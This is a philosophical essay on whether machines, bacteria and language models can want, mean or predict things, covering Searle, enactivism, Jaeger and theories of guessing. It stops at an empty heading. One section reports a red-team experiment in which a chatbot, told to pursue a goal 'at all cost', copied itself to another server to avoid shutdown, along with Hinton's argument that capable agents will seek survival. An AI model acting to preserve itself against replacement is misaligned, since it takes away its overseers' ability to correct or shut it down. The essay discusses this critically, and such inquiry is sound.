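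Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that someone has locked him in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. When the same people ask him about stories in English, his answers are equally good, and this time he understands them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

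1. A program is purely formal, meaning that it specifies which symbols to produce in response to which others, and identifies them only by their shapes.
2. To understand a story, one must know what its words are about.
3. A person can follow any program, however good, without knowing what the symbols are about.
4. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

Searle later presented his case as a derivation from axioms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* covers separately.

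Searle denies only that anything could think *just because* it runs the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial brain with neurons enough like ours could think too. He even allows that a quite different chemistry might work, as it might in Martians. He points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. But a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill really does add it up, so the comparison supports him only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic.

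### Looking for the understanding

One common answer, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. The system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle answers that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that if a suitable input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since it also processes information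 at some level of description.

The step from the man to the system is weak. A whole can lack a property that one of its parts has, as when a pregnant woman is awake while the baby inside her is asleep. So something inside the man might understand Chinese although he doesn't. But Searle is right that his critics need a reason to believe in this second understander. They can't simply cite its good answers, because the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. Dennett suspects that people find the story convincing only because they picture a far simpler program than the job would require.

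Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot that sees through a television camera and acts with arms and legs. Searle replies that they thereby concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, because they add causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

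Fodor, Dretske and Millikan could all accept the first half of this reply, since none of them thinks that a program alone gives symbols their content. But they would say that in the second half Searle looks for the content in the wrong place. On Millikan's theory, a state in a frog can mean food even though no cell in the frog knows anything about food. In the same way, a state of the robot might be about a hamburger even though the man who shuffles its symbols doesn't know it. A language model's training history isn't part of its program either, so we can't tell from an argument about programs alone whether that history gives its states content.

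Searle gives similar answers to other versions. If a program simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, the man could run it by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He admits that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he thinks they would stop once they learned that a formal program explained everything it did. Like List, he treats behaviour only as evidence of a mind, but he thinks finding out how the system works can cancel that evidence.

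Searle doesn't say which features of the brain produce understanding. He compares understanding to photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemistry, but biologists can say what photosynthesis produces and test for it. The Chinese room gives us no way to test whether a bacterium or an artificial brain has the right causal powers. The thought experiment is also about understanding a language, which isn't the same as wanting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a sophisticated robot might have a dog's consciousness, desires and beliefs without understanding any language.

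### Thirsty lawns and running water

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle (1992) compares three statements about thirst. A man who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty because he hasn't watered it for a week, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". The first statement is true because he has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and other philosophers call it original intentionality. The statement about the French sentence is also literally true, but the sentence's intentionality is derived. The statement about the lawn is only a figure of speech. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it isn't a kind of intentionality.

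The number on a thermostat's display has derived intentionality, as a thermometer's reading does. If the owner says that the thermostat wants the room warmer, she is speaking as if it had intentionality, just as she might say that her lawn is thirsty. Searle doesn't object to such talk as long as nobody takes it literally. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ", and doubts that anyone really believes the gut makes decisions as a brain does.

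Searle argues that if there were no difference between having a goal and behaving as if one had a goal, everything in the universe would have a mind. Everything obeys the laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, and people can describe any regularity as the pursuit of a goal. Someone could say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom, that it cleverly looks for the easiest route, and that it calculates the sizes of the rocks in its way, or that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Searle thinks it is absurd that everything would have a mind, so he concludes that there must be a difference.

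This argument works against anyone who thinks all descriptions in terms of wants are equally true, but not against Dennett, because the water fails his test for the same reason the lectern does. Bennett's unity condition and Millikan's account of functions also exclude the water. A person can therefore agree that water wants nothing without holding that wanting requires consciousness.

Searle is equally firm about McCarthy's thermostat. He holds that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that the study of the mind starts from facts like this, so any theory that denies them is false. He says openly that he is asserting this, not arguing for it. Many people would agree with him about the thermostat, but the same approach is less useful for a bacterium or a language model, because people don't start out agreeing about those.

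### The man who wants water but not H₂O

Searle gives a separate argument for tying aboutness to consciousness in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) and again in the 1992 book. Like the Mad Strangler example, it depends on how a person thinks of a thing. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Searle calls the particular way a mental state represents a thing its aspectual shape.

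Whatever the man does to get water also gets him H₂O, so his movements can't determine which of the two he wants. Asking him doesn't settle it, because we would also have to know what he means by the words. Searle argues that a description of his neurons can't settle it either, since nothing in a list of which neurons fire amounts to thinking of something as water. In a conscious thought, the aspect is the way the man thinks of the thing. But a man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, though there is nothing in his head then except neurons at work. Searle concludes that the sleeper's belief is a feature of his brain that can cause the conscious thought, much as a liquid is poison because of what it can do even when nobody drinks it. His connection principle says that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible in principle to consciousness.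 On this view, a creature that could never be conscious couldn't want water or H₂O, even if it went wherever the water was.

Searle considers the objection that some people might have the brain state that normally goes with wanting water, but have brains built so that they could never become aware of the desire. They would look for water like everyone else, and they seem to have a want that can't become conscious. Searle answers that the state is still of a kind that causes conscious desires, and that something in these people blocks it. This saves his principle that a want must be able to become conscious, but makes it very hard to test, because a permanent block that is part of someone's normal anatomy looks a lot like an inability to become aware of the desire.

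Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything other than consciousness that would separate real intentionality from the imitation. They say he doesn't explain why consciousness, rather than relative humidity or the time of day, should make the difference. They also doubt that the connection principle can be both plausible and controversial. It might mean only that a creature with no consciousness at all can't have beliefs. Most cognitive scientists could accept this, because the unconscious processes they study occur in creatures that are conscious at least some of the time.

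Alternatively, the principle might mean that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore test this with a word on the tip of someone's tongue. She can't produce the word, but her guesses have the right first letter and the right number of syllables more often than chance would explain, so something in her brain is already processing it. Once the word comes to her, her brain state has very different effects, so it may be a new state, just as shouting a sentence is a different event from whispering it. If so, the earlier state could never have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical, but anyone who wants to state the principle precisely has to answer it.

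The complaint about relative humidity is more serious, because consciousness isn't the only candidate for explaining intentionality. *Searle and the "Deep Unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle with Millikan's functions, which define intentionality without mentioning consciousness. Functions have trouble distinguishing a desire for water from a desire for H₂O, which is Searle's own example, because the two are the same substance and benefited everyone's ancestors in the same way. The difference may lie in how the desire connects with the man's other thoughts. Someone who wants H₂O as such will also have beliefs about hydrogen, and might accept a bottle labelled "H₂O" that the other man would refuse. It isn't clear that such connections require consciousness. It also isn't clear that consciousness explains the difference any better, because it is hard to say how wanting H₂O feels different from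 wanting water, apart from the words one thinks.

### Aboutness from experience

Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici defend versions of the view that all aboutness comes from phenomenal intentionality, the aboutness that a state has because of what it is like to be in it. When a woman sees an apple on a table, her experience already presents something red and round in front of her, without her first having a red sensation and then attaching a meaning to it. The experience is wrong if nothing is there. Horgan and Tienson argued in 2002 that a creature with exactly her experiences would share this aboutness even if it were a brain in a vat that had never been near an apple. It would seem to the brain that there was an apple in front of it, and the brain would be mistaken.

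They extend this to thought as well as perception. Galen Strawson gave the example of a Frenchman and an Englishman who speaks no French listening to the same news bulletin in French. Both hear the same sounds, but the Frenchman's experience is different because he understands the news. Critics reply that the difference may consist only of mental images, feelings and silent words that accompany his understanding. If they are right, what it is like to think something may not be enough to determine what the thought is about.

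The phenomenal view can account for two cases that are difficult for theories based on causes and functions. Swampman has thoughts about the car in front of him from the first moment, if he has experiences. The view also allows for Mendelovici's case of colour experiences that are always wrong, because their content depends on how things look and not on what reliably causes them to look that way. However, the view leaves consciousness itself unexplained, and it does not explain aboutness in terms of something simpler, as Dretske and Fodor wanted to do.

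The hardest problem for this view is unconscious belief. The person at the bus stop believes that her flat is on the third floor, but hasn't thought about it all day. She doesn't experience this belief, so it is unclear how experience could make it about her flat. Most of what anyone believes and wants at any given moment is like this.

Searle would say that the belief is about her flat because it can cause a conscious thought about her flat. Horgan and Tienson similarly allow unconscious states to get their aboutness from suitable connections with conscious ones. Kriegel has proposed, roughly, that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, so its aboutness comes from the interpreter's conscious thought. Mendelovici departs further from common sense by denying that such beliefs have any original intentionality. She thinks that at most people give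 them a derived kind by how they are disposed to understand themselves.

Each of these answers has a problem. Kriegel's resembles Dennett's intentional stance, and an ideal interpreter might well ascribe beliefs to a chess program too. The program's state would then be about the queen in the same way as the woman's belief is about her flat. The appeal to possible conscious thoughts has a different problem. Suppose she climbs the stairs while talking on her phone and stops at the third floor without thinking about it. Her belief guides her, and it seems odd that it is about the third floor only because of a conscious thought she isn't having. A theory based on what the belief does for her avoids this problem.

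On the phenomenal view, whether a language model means anything depends on whether it is conscious, unless its states can derive their aboutness from someone else's consciousness. The lack of an agreed test for consciousness in machines doesn't count against the view, but it means that someone who holds it can't be much more confident that a model means nothing than that it feels nothing.

### What an organism has to lose

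A bacterium has to keep making itself. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) explains how a cell does this. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of genes. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires tightly controlled conditions inside the cell. To control those conditions, the cell needs a membrane with proteins that let some substances through and keep others out, and its metabolism makes both the membrane and these proteins. Each part of the process depends on the others, and it all stops for good if the cell goes too long without energy and materials.

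In 1966 the philosopher Hans Jonas traced the origin of purpose to the way organisms stay alive. An organism continually replaces what it is made of, so it isn't tied to any particular matter, but it dies if it stops. Jonas called this "needful freedom". A few years later the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-creation, for the way a cell produces its own parts and boundary. Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo later built on both ideas in the enactive approach, which treats thinking and perception as developments of the way living things keep themselves going.

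On this view, sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it. Sugar is *food* only for something that can live on it, though the molecule is the same whether or not anything eats it. A thermostat does not depend on warmth in this way. If the boiler breaks and the room falls to 12 degrees, the people in the house suffer, but the thermostat is undamaged. If an electrician rewired it to cool the room whenever it was too cold, it would do this equally well and be no worse off.

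Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes a conflict in self-creation that Di Paolo noticed in 2005. A cell has to be open to its surroundings to take in matter and energy, but it also has to be closed to stay distinct from them. It manages both by adjusting what passes through its membrane as conditions change. Di Paolo thought this kind of adjustment was essential to having a point of view on the world. Self-creation alone either continues or stops, so it makes death bad for the cell but doesn't make one living condition better than another. A cell that can detect when it is running low on matter or energy, and respond, treats some conditions as better than others.

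The ball in the bowl has no stake in where it stops. A candle flame is a harder case, because it lasts only while it burns fuel, and it draws in the air it needs. It also melts wax and draws it up the wick, but it doesn't make the wick. Jaeger answers that organisms differ from flames because they use energy to build the structures that keep the process going.

Unlike Millikan's theory, the enactive view does not depend on an organism's history. On Millikan's theory, the states of a freshly made duplicate of a bacterium would have no content, like Swampman's. On the enactive view, sugar would matter to the duplicate at once, because it would starve without food like any other bacterium. An enactivist can likewise say that the magnetic bacterium in the southern pond goes wrong because the oxygen harms it now, whatever helped its ancestors.

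It is less clear that any of this amounts to wanting. An eighteenth-century sailor with scurvy needed vitamin C, which nobody had heard of, but he may have wanted only rum. What is good for a bacterium can also differ from what it seeks. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food and ignores some that it can. Its sensors respond to the molecules themselves, not to whether they nourish it. Self-maintenance explains why food is good for the bacterium, but explaining what it swims towards also requires knowing about its sensors.

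### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger argues that algorithms are not agents and that making them larger won't change this. One reason is that nobody gives an organism its most basic goal, which is to stay alive, whereas a program's goals come from the people who write it, choose its data and decide what counts as success, even if they do this very indirectly in a language model. A program also doesn't have to do anything to persist, since people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how it works.

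Another reason is that engineers separate software from hardware so that many programs can run on the same machine. A cell has no such separation, because the enzymes that read its genes are themselves products of genes and work only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. A robot's program can also act on the world, but only through sensors and motors that someone else has attached.

Jaeger also borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they must work out what is relevant before they can solve anything. Even a bacterium has mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. Jaeger says an algorithm operates only in a small world,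 where things are relevant only by a standard that people have supplied. He concludes that "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

Jaeger's argument about where goals come from proves less than he thinks. A sheepdog's wish to herd sheep is still its own even if a farmer helped breed and train the dog, and so are its perceptions. Jaeger could reply that the dog is alive, but that is a separate argument. The fact that a program can sit in storage doesn't clearly separate it from organisms either, since some bacteria form spores that do almost nothing for years and then revive when conditions improve.

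The argument about small worlds seems to confuse the format of a problem with the problem itself. Everything that reaches a language model is a sequence of items from a fixed list, so in one sense its world is well defined. But someone who asks it to make a letter sound less angry hasn't given it a definite target or set of steps. People can test whether it can handle such requests by looking at what it does with them. Jaeger predicts that algorithms can't compete with people when problems are vague or information is misleading. Testing that prediction wouldn't settle whether algorithms have goals of their own.

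His point about self-production is stronger because it describes a real difference between current programs and cells. He accepts that researchers have simulated self-production with cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life. But he follows the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in thinking that no simulation could capture everything an organism can do. This difference supports his conclusion about wanting only if wanting requires self-production. Jaeger says that agency in his sense needs no cognition or intention, so his bacterium "wants" food in a much weaker sense than the person at the bus stop wants to get home. A program might lack the bacterium's kind of wanting and have something closer to the person's.

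### Does a chatbot want to survive?

The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay applies the enactive view to stories about AI systems that want to stay alive. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it. He said the chatbot really didn't want to be shut down. The essay quotes instructions from an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company was dropping this aim and shutting the chatbot down, and explaining how it might copy itself. The essay concludes that today's systems show no evidence of having developed goals or desires of their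 own.

Anyone who hears the story without these instructions will think that the wish to survive came from nowhere. But Hinton told the writer that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's published account of its Claude 4 models, so the Apollo experiment may not settle whether his version was fair. He also argued, without relying on either case, that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

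The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't behave like this. If someone asks her to fetch a cup of coffee, she doesn't try to collect all the world's resources so that nobody can stop her. That is a good reply to extreme versions of the argument, but she would presumably step out of the way of a bus, partly because an injury would stop her from fetching the coffee. A modest version of Hinton's claim is therefore plausible for systems that plan well.

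Di Paolo objects instead that for a system that really cared, existing would come before any task, so survival couldn't be a mere subgoal. According to Quanta Magazine, a language model has nothing at stake when it produces text, because its words don't maintain it and the wrong ones won't make it fall apart.

Part of this disagreement is about what "want" means. A man who takes a dull job to pay his rent does want the job, though only for the sake of the rent. If the chatbot had a goal, it could have wanted to survive in the same way, as a means to that goal. The Apollo instructions explain where such a goal would have come from, but not whether the chatbot had one or was only continuing a story about a character who did. What happened on the server would look the same either way.

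### Breakable thermostats and self-repairing machines

Someone can accept everything that Jonas and Di Paolo say about cells and still deny that only living things can want. Even if wants first arose because organisms had to find food and avoid danger, it doesn't follow that only things with those needs can have wants. Similarly, feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm, but a feather on a hat is still a feather. Many human wants also have little to do with staying alive. For example, a dying novelist may want her last book published after her death.

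Defenders of the enactive view can reply that the novelist could never have wanted this if she hadn't been a living thing. That is true of every novelist so far. But suppose surgeons gradually replaced her organs and then her cells with parts that never wear out, while she went on talking about the book and correcting the proofs. At some point she would no longer rebuild herself, but it is hard to believe she would then stop wanting the book to be published. If the replacement parts left her with no experiences, some people would say she had stopped wanting anything, but their reason would be her loss of consciousness, not the end of her metabolism.

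It is also unclear why having something at stake should produce wants. Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat whose case cracks below 15 degrees, ruining the circuit. The thermostat's survival now depends on the temperature, and it helps protect itself by turning on the heating. But it works exactly as an ordinary thermostat does, and few people would say that the fragile case gives it a desire. An enactivist can answer that this thermostat protects its parts but doesn't make them. This is a fair reply, but it makes wanting depend on making one's own parts rather than on having something to lose, and it is harder to see why making one's own parts should turn a need into a want.

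The other common reply is that people could build machines that maintain themselves. Di Paolo agrees that this is conceivable. He told Quanta Magazine that such a "free artifact" would need a body whose parts depended on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that it would last. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but overheats when it does, so it must balance the two risks. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until the next day. Jaeger is more pessimistic about computers and predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. Both, however, think the obstacle is how today's machines are organised, not the fact that people made them.

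### A bacterium and a conscious machine

Suppose that a bacterium is alive but feels nothing. On Searle's view, it wants sugar only figuratively, as a lawn wants water. It has no conscious states and no capacity to produce any, so its states can't be about sugar. On the enactive view, it has a goal in as full a sense as a simple thing can, because it keeps itself alive and sugar helps it do so. Jaeger would also say that the cell has a point of view on its surroundings, though he denies that it has mental representations.

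Suppose that a machine is conscious but not alive. It runs on mains electricity, never repairs itself, and has a body that would last for centuries whatever it did. If it sees a red apple, the phenomenal view implies that its experience is about something red and round, just as a person's would be. The enactive view implies that nothing matters to the machine. This seems wrong if the machine can feel pain, because it would surely want agony to stop, even if the pain did no damage and nothing else mattered to it.

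But suppose instead that the machine were conscious only of colours and shapes, and found none of them pleasant or unpleasant. Its experiences could still be about things, and it could be wrong about what was in front of it, but there would be little reason to say that it wanted anything. So consciousness may be enough for a state to be about something, but not for wanting. Wanting seems to also require that some things be better or worse for the machine, which the enactive view tries to explain.

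Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) avoid choosing between life and consciousness by arguing, in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, that the two go together. (This is the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett, not the philosopher Jonathan Bennett.) They argue that natural selection makes some states attractive to an organism and others repulsive, and that these felt qualities motivate it to act. They sum this up as "death grounds meaning". They also treat the enactive approach as compatible with computation, provided that "computation" means physical changes in a system rather than manipulating abstract symbols. On their account, human consciousness, including the ability to report what one is aware of, requires experiences with this felt quality.

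If Bennett and colleagues are right, a creature that could do everything a person does without feeling anything is impossible, and a conscious machine for which nothing was ever good or bad is at least very unlikely. But a bacterium can swim towards one chemical and away from another by a mechanism that biologists describe without mentioning feelings. Bennett and colleagues therefore need to show that at some point in evolution organisms had to start feeling attraction and repulsion, and that no unfeeling mechanism could have had the same effect. A critic who thinks an unfeeling mechanism could have will still separate the question of whether a system has anything at stake from the question of whether there is anything it is like to be that system.

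## What counts as a guess or a prediction

A system might guess even if it has nothing to lose, so we should consider guessing separately from wanting. Engineers say a language model predicts the next word, some neuroscientists say the brain predicts what the eyes will send it next, and country people say low-flying swallows predict rain. They mean different things by "predict", and something can predict in one sense but not the others.

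### Four senses of prediction

Swallows predict rain only in the sense that rain often follows when they fly low. This is a *correlation* between a present state and a later event, so the swallows have made no mistake if it stays dry. In the same way, a tree stump makes no mistake if its number of rings doesn't match the tree's age.

A *scorable forecast* is an output that people can compare with what happens, such as "70 per cent chance of rain". This requires a rule for reading the output as a claim about a later event, but the rule can come entirely from the reader.

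*Self-correction* requires a state that prepares the system for one outcome and that the system itself changes if the outcome is different. A child who misses a ball because it bounced higher than she was ready for will hold her hands higher next time, without anyone having to tell her she was wrong.

To *guess* is to answer a question without being certain of the answer. A woman at a bus stop who guesses ten minutes is answering the question of how long she will wait, and would admit that it might be five or twenty.

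| | Correlation | Scorable forecast | Self-correction | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | Only on a reader's rule | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only on a reader's rule | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Only on a reader's rule | Doubtful | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Some programs | Disputed |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

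When a thermostat turns on the heating, the room is usually warmer half an hour later. If the boiler is broken, the room stays cold, but nothing in the thermostat changes as a result. It regulates the temperature without making a forecast that it could correct. Some newer thermostats do make forecasts. They record how long the house takes to warm up and start the heating earlier if the house was still cold at seven the day before.

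A bacterium compares the sugar level around it with the level a few seconds earlier. It keeps going if the level is rising, and tumbles and changes direction if it is falling. The bacterium would do the same if it were only reacting to the latest change, though someone could call this correcting a failed prediction.

A chess program works out the reply it would make in its opponent's place, and many programs also print an estimated chance of winning. If the opponent plays something else, an ordinary program calculates again from the new position, but it will work out the same reply the next time the earlier position arises. A program that learns from its own games can change its estimate.

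With a language model, a separate training program makes the corrections. The model's settings usually stay fixed once people are using it, but the words that actually come still change the probabilities it gives to later words. If a story about a bank turns out to take place beside a river, "fish" becomes more probable and "loan" less so.

### Grading a forecast

The logarithmic scoring rule grades a forecast by the probability it gave to what actually happened:

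score = log₂ (probability given to the true answer)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. Suppose two people answer a question with two possible answers. One gives 80 per cent to the true answer and loses 0.32 bits. The other gives 99 per cent to the false answer, which leaves 1 per cent for the true one, and loses 6.64 bits. Someone who gives 50 per cent to each answer loses 1 bit whichever is true.

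The rule also rewards honesty, because a person's expected loss is lowest when she states the probability she believes. If she is 80 per cent sure of something and says so, she should expect to lose 0.72 bits. If she says 99 per cent instead, she should expect to lose 1.34 bits, and if she says 50 per cent, she will lose 1 bit.

However, the rule needs only a number and an outcome, regardless of where the number came from. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days in a town, and a card reading "70 per cent chance of rain" stays pinned up for a year. The card will lose about 0.88 bits a day on average. A pessimist who is sure of rain and says 99 per cent every morning will lose about 2 bits. The card scores better than the pessimist, even though it doesn't expect anything. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, would not count the card as intelligent, because he requires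 a system to benefit from its predictions as well as make them.

Developers normally begin training a language model by applying this same rule to the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. A good score therefore shows that the model forecasts text well, but doesn't settle whether it expects anything. The score is still some evidence about how the model works inside, because nobody could pin up enough cards to forecast text that hadn't been written yet, just as nobody could build Block's table of conversations. A model that does this well must be doing something more complicated.

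### How people guess

Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. His evidence is what people can sensibly say. Suppose Anna has 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people have one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "Anna" is a good answer, even though she will probably lose. Holguín argues that the chance can be as small as we like. If Anna has two of a million tickets and everyone else has one, it can still be reasonable to think that she will win.

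People don't name a winner just because the question pushes them to name somebody, since they will happily answer "no one" if asked who they are *sure* will win. It is also reasonable to say that you have no idea who will win, but Holguín replies that this is just as true when Anna has 99 of the 100 tickets, and in that case nobody would doubt that a person who says "Anna" is reporting what they think.

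Holguín finds a strong case that thinking is the same as believing, because it is very odd to say "I think it's raining, but I don't believe it is", though he doesn't insist that they are the same. If they are, guessing is much closer to belief than it looks. Guessing and believing could still differ, because he holds that a reasonable thought must be a guess that is in some sense not arbitrary. Calling "heads" looks arbitrary, which would explain why people can sensibly guess heads without believing that the coin will land heads.

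Some guesses are better than others, and probability alone doesn't explain which. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, imagine a student, Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Judging by earlier students with the same choice, the chances that he will go to each are 38 per cent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange one, although it is far more likely than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although at 70 per cent it is slightly more likely than "Yale or Harvard" at 68.

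Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off. A guesser wants to be right, but she also wants to say something informative, and "somewhere" is certain to be right and no use to anyone. They measure how good a guess looks to the guesser as

value = P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the guess is true and Q is the share of the possible answers that it excludes. J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser cares about being informative. "Yale" excludes three schools out of four, so Q is ¾. With J at 16, which makes the arithmetic easy, the guesses come out like this:

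| Guess | P | Q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | ¾ | 0.38 × 8 = 3.04 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | ½ | 0.68 × 4 = 2.72 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | ¼ | 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 0.70 | ¼ | 0.70 × 2 = 1.40 |
| Not Yale | 0.62 | ¼ | 0.62 × 2 = 1.24 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 × 1 = 1.00 |

"Yale" is the best guess when J is above 10.25. Between 2.80 and 10.25 the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", between 1.67 and 2.80 it is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", and below 1.67 it is "one of the four". "Not Yale" is never the best guess, whatever the value of J, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" excludes just as many schools and is more probable. In general, a good guess that includes one answer also includes every more probable answer.

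The best guess also depends on the question. If someone asks only whether Latif will go to Yale, the best guess is "no", which has a 62 per cent chance of being right. So the same person should guess "Yale" in reply to one question and "not Yale" in reply to another, without learning anything in between. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) presents this kind of conflict as a real problem, since a person's guesses ought to fit together, and argues that appealing to a change of context doesn't solve it.

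Skipper's *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* argues that the formula breaks some plausible rules for good guesses and proposes a different formula. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) offers a simpler account that doesn't assign values to guesses in this way. All of these accounts keep the trade-off between being right and being specific.

### What a program would need in order to guess

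A program of a few lines could take the four percentages and a value for J and print "Yale", following the formula more exactly than any person does. The formula does not require a guesser to feel anything. Dorst and Mandelkern say they are describing the problem a mind solves when it guesses, and they leave open how the mind solves it and whether it does so consciously.

But the theory starts from someone who already has a question, has degrees of confidence in the possible answers and is better off, as far as the question goes, with a true answer than a false one. The short program meets none of these conditions. Its 38 per cent is about Latif only because the person who typed it in was thinking of him, and nothing in the program depends on whether he goes to Yale.

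Suppose instead that a program for a student magazine worked out the percentages for each school from past records, sent each student's copy to the school it had picked, and changed its percentages when copies came back. It would have alternatives, a confidence in each, a reason to pick just one and a way to find out when it was wrong. Dennett would probably say that it guesses where Latif will go, and Searle would say that it only behaves as if it were guessing. They would disagree about whether the program's states are about Latif at all, and no theory of what makes a guess good can settle that.

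### A slime mould that slows down on time

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as a single cell big enough to see, which crawls about a centimetre an hour. For *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) put pieces of it in a narrow lane at 26 degrees and 90 per cent humidity and measured its progress every ten minutes. After a few hours, they made the air cooler and drier, at 23 degrees and 60 per cent humidity, for ten minutes at a time, three times at regular intervals. The mould slowed down each time. Then they left the air warm and damp.

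After three spells of dry air, many of the moulds also slowed down when the next spell would have come. With spells an hour apart, 30 per cent slowed down once, 20 per cent twice and 10 per cent three times, while 40 per cent didn't do so at all. Saigusa and colleagues tried intervals from 30 to 90 minutes and saw the effect at every one. They didn't count any mould that was slowest a little before or after the right moment. They also compared the moulds with others that had not had the three spells.

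Hours later, after the rhythm had disappeared, a single spell of dry air sometimes brought it back, and the mould slowed down again about an hour afterwards. One spell carries no information about an interval, so the mould must have kept some trace of the old one. Saigusa and colleagues were careful about calling this recall, because it happened with intervals of 60 minutes but not with 40 or 80.

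Their explanation is that many chemical processes in the cell rise and fall, each at its own rate. Normally they are out of step, so their effects on the mould's speed cancel out. Regular spells of dry air push the processes with a matching rhythm into step. When the spells stop, these processes stay in step for a while, and the mould slows each time they reach the same point in their cycle. Similarly, if somebody shook a rail of pendulums of different lengths once a second, those of the right length would go on swinging together after the shaking stopped.

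The mould's slowing down correlates with the next dry spell, and an observer can score it as a forecast. It is less clear that the mould corrects itself. It stops slowing down after one to three missed spells, but in the model this doesn't involve learning that the dry air has stopped coming. The processes drift out of step because their natural rates differ slightly, and they would drift in the same way if the dry air were still on its way. So "anticipates" is a fair word for what the mould does, but on this model it never detects that it was wrong. To call it a guess, we would also need some sign that the mould had alternatives, such as a second interval it could have settled on and didn't.

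### Popper's amoeba

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that all knowledge grows by trial and error, an amoeba's as much as Einstein's. A mutation gives an amoeba a slightly different way of living. The amoeba leaves descendants if this suits its surroundings, and dies if it doesn't. Einstein also tried things out and threw away what failed, but Popper thought he differed from the amoeba because he looked for his errors on purpose. Einstein could write a theory down, criticise it, and reject it if it failed, without dying for the mistake.

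Natural selection corrects a population, but an individual amoeba with the wrong mutation doesn't revise anything. Nor is a mutation much like a guess in Dorst and Mandelkern's sense. A person making such a guess would favour "Yale" over "NYU" if Yale were more likely, whereas mutations don't favour the changes that are most likely to help.

Popper's comparison is still useful because it shows that trial and error can produce something that fits the future without anyone having thought about the future. Birds fly south before winter because earlier birds that stayed often died. A young bird on its first journey may never have seen snow, so any prediction of winter we attribute to it was corrected through the errors of earlier birds rather than its own.

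### Brains that predict their own input

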